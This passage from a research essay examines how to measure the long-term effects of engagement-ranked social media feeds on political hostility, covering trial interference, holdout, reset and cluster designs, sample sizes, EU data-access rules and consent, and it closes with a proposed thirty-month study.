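The indirect effects that such a trial misses can be large. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a nationwide Facebook experiment in the United States that let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through friends, so the direct effect was only 18 percent of the total. There is no reason to expect the same ratio for political hostility.

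Platforms have also seen changes perform differently after launch than in their own tests. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in two rounds of testing but improved platform metrics after each launch. They suggest that creators redesigned their thumbnails once the format was public, and that the content it favored then gained further exposure. Changes to ranking formulas also had larger effects after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao don't report how large these differences were, and a comparison after a launch can pick up the effects of other changes. The outcomes were commercial, not political.

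Interference probably makes most small trials understate the effect of changing everyone's feed. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because less polarized users share less polarizing content. But a small trial could also overstate the benefit, because if every feed demoted insults, politicians might learn to write insults that the classifier misses.

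### One model trained by both groups

The treatment and control groups can affect each other even if they have no friends or posters in common, because the system learns from both. Suppose a platform tests a ranking that tries out more kinds of videos, and a certain kind of mocking video gets many replies. If both rankings use the same model, the control group will soon see more of these videos too.

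Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They attribute it to the feedback loop between the two competing algorithms, which they distinguish from the loop between an algorithm and its own users. The latter doesn't distort the result because it is part of what a test should measure.

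Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a test on a large commercial recommender, which promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Users in the other countries also began to watch more of it, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. They acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the shared model had spread the treatment's effects across borders. Luo and colleagues consider their estimates from the sleep-reminder campaign to be lower bounds because the treatment could have affected the control group in the same way. They expect this effect to be small, since only 10 percent of users received the treatment and it changed about 0.25 percent of those users' recommendations.

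When the control group partly receives the treatment, the bias is toward zero. Comparisons between two learning algorithms are less predictable. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that shared data can even reverse which algorithm looks better. Here is an invented example:

| Clicks per 100 posts | Running alone | Sharing data in a trial |
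|---|---|---|
| Cautious system, which always shows what has done best so far | 5 | 8 |
| Exploring system, which also tries other posts | 7 | 7 |

The cautious system, running alone, keeps showing mediocre posts after an unlucky start. The exploring system finds posts that get 8 clicks per 100, but it loses one click by experimenting. In a joint trial, the cautious system shows the posts the exploring system found without losing that click, so it looks better than the exploring system. If those posts are hostile, the cautious system will also look more hostile, although it would never have found them alone.

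Li and colleagues found that the reversal occurs when the worse algorithm explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the trial still correctly shows which algorithm is better.

A data-diverted experiment prevents the leak by training each algorithm only on data from its own group. But *BAFF* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, describes a trade-off in which removing bias makes data scarce. An algorithm that learns from 1 percent of users will predict less accurately than one that learns from everybody. In a political study, it might show fewer infuriating posts only because it is worse at finding them. Brennan and colleagues add that scarce data may hurt one algorithm more than the other, biasing the comparison in a new way.

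Little of the treatment leaks into the control group in the browser-extension experiments, because a few thousand participants contribute almost nothing to the training data of a platform with hundreds of millions of users. But the platform's model keeps learning from everyone else, so these experiments can't show what it would learn if the whole population had a calmer feed and stopped replying to insults.

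### Phones and other platforms

A treatment that changes only part of what people see will usually have a smaller effect than one that changes everything. Stray and colleagues altered feeds only in desktop browsers, and recruited people who said that at least 30 percent of their social media use was on a desktop. For someone at that minimum, a proportional correction would multiply the effect by 3.3, raising the average reduction in polarization from 0.027 to 0.09 standard deviations. Participants who did a larger share of their browsing on a desktop would need a smaller correction.

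Effects may not be proportional to exposure, though. If a few hostile posts a day are enough to cause most of the harm, removing them from the desktop feed but not the phone feed would have almost no effect, and removing them from both could have far more than 3.3 times the estimated effect. If a few minutes a day of calmer posts are enough to produce most of the benefit, changing the phone feed as well would add little.

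Whether the influence of other platforms counts as an error depends on the question the trial is meant to answer. A regulator considering a rule for X alone wants to know the rule's effect when people also use TikTok and may move some of their time there. A trial that leaves TikTok unchanged is right for that purpose. But the rule would also apply to X's phone app, so a trial run only on desktop understates its effect.

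### What an average near zero leaves open

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect most of these problems to bias estimates toward zero, though they allow that overestimates are possible. They argue that the many null results may often be artifacts. But the bias alone is no reason to assume a hidden effect, because a trial that misses four fifths of any effect would estimate a true effect of 0.1 SD as 0.02 SD and would still estimate zero if there were no effect.

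An average effect near zero can also result from opposite changes in different users, as in the opinion models. Such changes would make the treated group's answers more spread out than the control group's, but the difference is easy to miss. If a feed raised hostility by 0.2 SD in half of its users and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, regardless of their earlier attitudes, the standard deviation would grow by only 2 percent.

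Harm to a small minority, such as the few people who see most of the misleading posts, barely changes the average across all participants. Analyzing that group separately may not reveal the harm either, because the margin of error grows as the group shrinks. If the average for all participants has a margin of error of 0.03 SD, the margin is about 0.09 SD for a tenth of them and 0.3 SD for one in a hundred. A harmful effect of 0.25 SD in that last group would be smaller than the margin of error.

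The same data would fit equally well if the feed had made that group 0.25 SD less hostile or had not affected it. Someone who believes in the harm therefore needs a separate reason, such as an effect measured in similar people.

Testing many subgroups after a trial is a poor way to find one that the treatment affected. Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 subgroup tests in their Facebook experiment. At the usual 5 percent level, about 14 would come out significant by chance even if the treatment had no effect on anyone, so researchers correct for the number of tests.

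*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor. To check whether the filter had helped some people and hindered others, the researchers divided the first trial's 100,000 participants by how often they had visited the site in the previous month, whether they had posted anything and whether they had seen any offensive comments. They found no strong evidence that the effects differed between these groups. Large opposing effects among frequent and occasional visitors are therefore unlikely. The result is less informative about the most exposed users, because they were grouped with everyone else who had seen at least one offensive comment, 41 percent of the participants.

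Before their experiment, Stray and colleagues committed to comparing people by how much toxic content they had been seeing. They have left those results for a later paper. Because they chose the comparison in advance, a difference between heavily and lightly exposed users would be more convincing than one found by searching through hundreds of groups.

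## Study designs that could measure long-run effects

The most direct way to measure an effect over years is to keep a holdout group off the algorithm, as Twitter did, and to survey that group and other users repeatedly.

### Holdouts that last for years

Facebook has kept a holdout for its advertising since 2013. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the company shows no ads to a random 0.5 percent of its more than 3 billion users, or about 15 million people, who don't know they are in a test. In 2022 the researchers surveyed 13,449 of these users and 39,717 who did see ads, and used real offers of money to find out how much each would accept to give up Facebook for a month. The median was about $31, with no significant difference between the groups, but people who saw ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook. The two groups had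 been Facebook users for similar lengths of time, which suggests that ads had not driven many people away.

A company can keep a randomly assigned difference between users in place for nine years, and researchers can survey both groups at the end. If the company withheld engagement-trained ranking from one group, the comparison would show how years of an engagement-trained feed affect one person while everyone else keeps that feed.

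A single survey at the end would not show how the effect developed. A gap of 0.1 SD after nine years could have appeared in the first month or grown a little every year. Surveys have to start before the treatment and continue throughout.

Keeping people in the group would also be harder than it was for Facebook. Few users complain about not seeing ads, but the chronological feed in the Meta experiments cut time on Facebook by a fifth. Some members would leave, open a second account or move to TikTok. The company would also have to maintain the old feed while it redesigned the rest of the platform, because otherwise researchers could not tell the effects of ranking from those of a poorly maintained feed.

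### New users from their first day

When a holdout is made up of existing users, both groups have already used the algorithm. A platform can avoid this by assigning people to a feed when they open an account, before either group has a user model or follows accounts that the algorithm introduced. This design could detect the quick, permanent effects that removal trials miss.

The main weakness of assigning new users to different feeds is that many soon leave, and the feed affects how many. Suppose 60 percent of people with the engagement-trained feed are still active after a year, compared with 45 percent of those with a chronological feed. Comparing only the active users would be unfair, because some people in the first group stayed only because of their feed. Researchers therefore have to survey everyone they assigned, including those who left, which makes the average effect smaller. If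 the engagement-trained feed changes those who stay by 0.10 SD and has no effect on those who leave, the average effect is 0.06 SD.

People who open new accounts also aren't always new to ranked feeds. An adult who joins X in 2026 has probably used other ranked feeds for years, and may have had an X account before.

### The same feed for everyone afterwards

While two groups see different feeds, a difference in their anger could come from the posts they saw that day or from a lasting change in the people. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separates immediate effects from lasting ones. After a treatment of typically about three months, both groups get the same treatment again. The groups now differ only in their earlier treatment, so any remaining gap shows how it changed them.

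Google used this post-period test to study whether ads change people's later willingness to click on ads. The original paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that people became less inclined to click after seeing poor ads and more inclined after seeing good ones. Google then cut the number of ads in mobile search results by about half over two years, although showing more might have looked better in a short test. Repeated exposure can evidently change users in ways that short tests miss, but learning to ignore ads is very different from becoming hostile toward a political party.

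A post-period is also the best way to measure how fast an effect fades. Suppose hostility is 0.10 SD higher in the treatment group when the treatment ends, and both groups then use the same feed for 12 weeks. The gap would still be 0.10 SD if none of it fades, 0.08 SD if 2 percent of the remaining gap fades each week, and 0.03 SD if 10 percent does.

This design gives no results until the treatment has ended. Hohnhold and colleagues solve this by giving the new treatment each day to a fresh random set of people who normally have the old one. On that day, these people and the long-treated group get the same treatment but differ in their past exposure. Repeating the comparison let the researchers track how users changed. In ten tests of changes to the ad system, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve and then stayed there. A political study could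 give a few thousand people with chronological feeds the ranked feed for one day and ask them the same question about anger as its long-term users.

The method is harder to apply to social media. After the treatment, the two groups have different user models and follow different accounts, so the same ranking formula shows them different posts. Seven weeks of X's algorithm also changed people's chronological feeds, so returning everyone to a chronological feed is not enough. During the post-period, the feed should contain only accounts that each person followed before the study. The method also misses reactions by people outside the test, who were advertisers at Google and would be politicians and other posters on social media.

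### Resetting or freezing the user model

Luo and colleagues concluded that the sleep-reminder campaign had lasting effects because the recommender learned from it, but some users may instead have formed a habit of staying up. The platform could have tested this by erasing what the system had learned that week about a random half of the treated users. If the extra viewing had stopped in that half, the system's learning would have been the cause, but if it had continued, habit would be the better explanation.

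A crossed design applies this idea to a long treatment. For a year, one group has an engagement-trained feed and the other has a chronological feed. The platform then resets the user model for half of each group and gives everyone the engagement-trained feed. The table shows an invented result, assuming that the feed draws on the same accounts as before the study.

| Hostile share of political posts | Model kept, first day | Model reset, first day | Model reset, after 8 weeks |
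|---|---|---|---|
| Had the engagement-trained feed | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Had the chronological feed | 41% | 40% | 42% |

The 5-point gap in hostile share on the first day comes from what the system had stored about each group, and the reset removes it. But four points return within eight weeks, because the system learns again from users who now respond differently. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, so their earlier feeds must have caused this difference in responses, which is user drift. If only the feed had drifted, the two groups with reset models would have ended with the same hostile share.

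A reset feed is less relevant at first, which may annoy people, but it should annoy both reset groups about equally. Erasing everything is a harder problem, because a model shared by all users, like X's, could recover much of the lost information after a few replies.

A platform could also freeze the user models of one group at the start of the treatment. The ranking formula would keep working, but the system would no longer learn from what these people do. A widening gap in outcomes between them and people with the ordinary feed would be direct evidence that the learning matters. However, a frozen model would become outdated and, after two years, still recommend posts about an old hobby. The researchers would therefore have to check whether the gap arose only because people with frozen models used the platform less.

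### Whole regions or groups of friends

None of these designs measures what happens when everyone's feed changes. To measure that, a platform has to randomize whole regions, or clusters of users who mostly follow one another, and train a separate model for each treatment. The people around each participant then get the same treatment as the participant.

The number of regions limits precision, however many people the researchers survey. Suppose 1 percent of the variation in hostility is between regions and the rest is between people within them. To detect an effect of 0.03 SD, the study would need about 174 regions per group, even if it surveyed every resident. With the 50 US states, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.08 SD or larger. Surveying people before the treatment would improve precision, because regional averages tend to change slowly.

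Clusters of friends are more numerous than cities, but people also see posts from outside their cluster. If a third of the posts a person sees come from outside, the study captures only part of the effect of friends' feeds. Both designs also miss much of the effect on politicians, because a senator who writes for a national audience has little reason to change tone when the feed changes in a few cities. Only randomizing entire countries would test this effect, and there are too few countries for a precise answer.

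### Rollouts and legal changes

When a platform launches a new feed in some places before others, or a law requires one, researchers can compare the change in the affected places with the change elsewhere:

effect = (affected places after − before) − (other places after − before)

Comparing changes over time across places in a staggered rollout removes differences that were there all along, such as one country being more polarized than another, but not differences in trend. If a company launches first where an election is approaching, the campaign's effects will look like effects of the feed. Choosing the order of launches by lottery would solve this. A staggered rollout also measures effects only until the last places get the feed, so a rollout that takes six months can't show what happens after two years.

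Researchers could compare Reddit users in the EU with those elsewhere, before and after Reddit introduces the option of a recommender system not based on profiling. EU law requires very large platforms to offer this option, and the EU added Reddit to the list of such platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Studies of laws that let users turn off profiling would probably detect no effect, because an option affects only those who choose it. If 2 percent of users switched and their hostility fell by 0.1 standard deviations (SD), the average effect would be 0.002 SD. Detecting that would take about 3.9 million people in each group. Comparing the switchers with other users would not solve the problem, because people who choose to turn off profiling differ from other users in other ways. A law that turned profiling off by default would be much more informative.

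### Feeds that researchers control

Researchers who rerank feeds with a browser extension could easily add a follow-up period by stopping the reranking and continuing the surveys. But they can't freeze or reset the platform's user model, and participants would have to keep the extension installed for years.

Researchers who run their own recommendation service have full control over it. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers a personalized daily newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. All subscribers have consented to take part in research, so each new experiment starts with a pool of participants.

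POPROX builds its user model from the headlines a person has clicked on. A researcher could reset the model by deleting that list or freeze it by ignoring new clicks, so the crossed design would be easy to run. However, the shared model does not keep learning. Higley and colleagues trained it on another news dataset because they had too little data, and they say the system cannot currently retrain it daily.

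POPROX faces the same pressure as a company to keep its subscribers. It could show whether a recommender narrows the range of news people get or changes what they know, but it is poorly suited to studying outrage because its emails carry news agency reports, with no replies, likes or insults from strangers.

### How many people a study needs

For two groups of equal size, a study with an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations at the 5 percent level needs this many people in each:

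n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For an effect of 0.03 SD, n is about 17,400. Halving the effect would quadruple n.

Surveying people before the treatment reduces the sample size a study needs, because much of the variation between people existed beforehand and researchers can adjust for it. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the study needs only 1 − r² times as many people. With r = 0.8, that is 36 percent as many, or about 6,300 per group.

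The required sample size counts only people who answer the last survey, so the study must enroll many more. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey, 5,700 the second and 3,739 the third, so only 22 percent remained after a few months. The table shows how many people to enroll per group at that retention rate and at a higher one.

| Correlation with first survey | Needed at the end | To enroll if 40% remain | To enroll if 22% remain |
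|---|---|---|---|
| No first survey | 17,400 | 43,600 | 79,300 |
| 0.5 | 13,100 | 32,700 | 59,500 |
| 0.8 | 6,300 | 15,700 | 28,500 |

The correlation will usually fall as the years pass. It was 0.79 over two years for hostile sexism in the YouTube panel, but it is probably much lower for passing anger.

A larger sample doesn't correct the bias from selective dropout. Suppose 2 percent of one group drop out because their feed infuriates them, and these people are 1.5 SD more hostile than the group's average. Average hostility among those who remain is then 0.03 SD lower, a difference as large as the effect the study is meant to detect. It is therefore better to pay participants well for every survey, including participants who have quit the platform, than to enroll a larger sample and lose many of them.

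### What to measure

Emotions change quickly, so researchers need many short reports instead of one long survey. Stray and colleagues placed one question a week in people's feeds, chosen at random from five. If two single reports of anger by the same person correlate at 0.3, the averages of two sets of 12 reports correlate at about 0.84. Researchers should also send some questions by text message at random times, because answers given in the feed mostly reflect the post above the question.

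A survey of beliefs should include both true and false claims that favor each side. A useful score is the percentage of true claims a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Someone who believes 70 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones scores 40 points. If that person becomes suspicious of everything and believes only 50 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones, the score is still 40, but counting only the false claims would make the change look like an improvement.

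A long-run study needs a separate feeling thermometer for each party, as in shorter studies. It also has to measure exposure from logs of what appeared on the screen on every device. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million posts and comments this way, but only on desktop computers. Researchers should rate hostility in posts from all years with the same version of a classifier, since a newer version might rate the same posts as more hostile.

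Existing studies don't measure the state of the recommender's model of each user. Each month, the platform could have its system score the same 200 test posts for every participant. The researchers would record how much higher the predicted chance of a reply is for the hostile posts than for the civil ones. To measure the user's own reactions separately, the platform could fill one in every 200 places in the feed with a random test post, whatever its score. People's reactions to those posts don't depend on what the system has learned to select.

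Without such help, researchers could try to infer preferences from logs with the method that Carroll and colleagues tested on simulated users.

### Access to platform data

The best legal route to such data is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For non-public data, they need a national regulator to approve them as "vetted researchers".

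The second kind covers most of what a study of drift needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), which sets out the procedure, lists individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. But the law covers only data that companies already hold, so it gives researchers no right to make a platform run a new experiment, freeze a user model or survey its users.

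*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, summarizes the seven conditions that applicants must meet. They include affiliation with a research organization, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Coimisiún na Meán decides most applications because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

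A regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this deadline. If it approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes or mediation, but commercial concerns are not an automatic reason to refuse. Researchers may have to analyze the data inside a secure system without taking a copy.

In practice, researchers have barely been able to use this route. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any, according to Bruns's notes on the talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026).

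Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe the rejection of their application for TikTok data on the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened and failed five of the seven conditions. They could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

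Access to public data is further along, partly because the Commission has enforced the law, fining X for failing to comply. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, the decision established that charging researchers can unlawfully restrict their access and that platforms can't refuse public data to people without an institutional affiliation. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers can use public posts to study what people write, but the posts don't show which people saw them.

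A new experiment would still need a company's cooperation. Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) report in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* that some platforms suggested that researchers state hypotheses for the platforms to test. That would leave the company in control of the data and of any changes to the algorithm, which is a serious weakness given Facebook's unreported emergency changes in 2020. Alternatively, a platform under investigation can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding commitments, as Peers explains, and these might include a long-term holdout with outside supervision.

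### Consent and suspected harm

Facebook's holdout included people without their consent. That may be acceptable for a group that sees no ads, but a study of political feelings uses sensitive data and could affect how people vote. Stray and colleagues obtained informed consent from all participants and approval from a university ethics board. Requiring consent can make the sample less representative, because the 1.3 percent of people who accepted Facebook's invitation in 2020 may differ from the rest. Researchers must also tell participants that their feeds may change, but need not say which posts they are studying.

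A harder question is whether researchers may expose people to something they suspect is harmful. Giving existing or new users the engagement-trained feed adds no risk, because they would have had it anyway. Adding hostile posts to someone's feed does add risk. Four extra posts a day is defensible for a week, but would not be for two years. A long study should therefore vary only how much of the usual exposure it removes.

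A long-run feed experiment can protect participants the way medical trials do. An independent board can review the results every few months and end the study if one group is doing clearly worse. Everyone should then be able to choose the better feed.

Consent is least workable when a study changes the feeds of whole regions. Researchers can't get a signed form from each of millions of people, and anyone who opts out still sees posts by neighbors whose feeds were changed. Smaller studies also affect participants' friends and the people who post, for instance when reranking hides a politician's posts from participants before an election. Public notice, the right to opt out and approval by a regulator protect people less than consent does, so a regional study should test only feeds that a platform could responsibly launch for everyone.

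### A study lasting thirty months

A single study could combine the compatible designs. A large platform would run it with consenting adults in three EU countries, assigning feeds by account so that they also apply on phones. Outside researchers would hold the list of assignments, publish their plan in advance and receive a record of every change to the algorithm.

For 24 months, existing users get either a chronological feed or one of two engagement-trained feeds:

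- The learning feed is the platform's ordinary feed.
- The frozen feed uses the same ranking formula, but each person's user model stops updating on the first day.

A separate sample of new users gets either the learning or the chronological feed from the day they join.

In months 25 to 27, everyone gets a chronological feed limited to the accounts they followed before their first assigned feed. The platform then resets the user models of a random half of each group. In months 28 to 30, everyone gets the learning feed, still limited to those accounts.

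The main outcome is how warmly participants feel toward supporters of parties they said at the start they would never vote for. Participants answer a survey before the study, every six months during the treatment, and at months 27 and 30. In each survey they also rate 20 claims, some true and some false, and they report their anger every week. The platform logs exposure, scores the test posts each month and places some of them in the feed.

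The study makes three main comparisons. Among existing users, it compares the learning feed with each of the other two feeds, and among new users it compares the learning feed with the chronological one. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 11,900 people per group, if each comparison is tested at a third of the 5 percent level and the correlation between the first survey and the one at month 24 is 0.7. If 45 percent answer the month-24 survey, the platform must enroll 26,400 people per group, or 132,000 across the five groups. That is fewer than the 193,880 who consented to take part in Facebook's research in 2020.

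| Claim | Result in favor | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The feed drifts | The hostile share of the learning feed rises further above that of the frozen feed | The two shares change in parallel |
| Users drift | People with the learning feed become colder toward other parties, or more reactive to hostile test posts, than people with the chronological feed | Neither differs between the groups |
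| Feed and user push each other further | The learning group becomes colder than the frozen group, and the gap is wider at month 24 than at month 12 | The groups stay alike, or a gap appears early and stops growing |
| The change lasts | The gap from month 24 is still there at month 27 | The gap has gone by month 27 |

If the learning and frozen groups both became colder than the chronological group by the same amount, engagement-based ranking would be changing people, but not through a spiral. If the learning feed became more hostile while reactions to the test posts stayed the same, the system would only be getting better at finding what people had always responded to. If, after the reset, the hostile share rose again faster among people who had spent two years with the learning feed than among those who had the chronological one, the first group's tastes would have changed, and the change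 would have lasted through three months of a calmer or at least neutral selection of posts.

A null result would also be informative, because with this many people the margin of error for each main comparison is about 0.02 SD. If new users showed a difference but existing users did not, earlier exposure would probably have hidden the effect in existing users. If neither group showed a difference, it would be very hard to defend the claim that the platform's engagement-trained feed gradually makes its average user more hostile, at least through the user's own feed. The study would not test the effect of other people's feeds, because the other users in those countries would have kept theirs.
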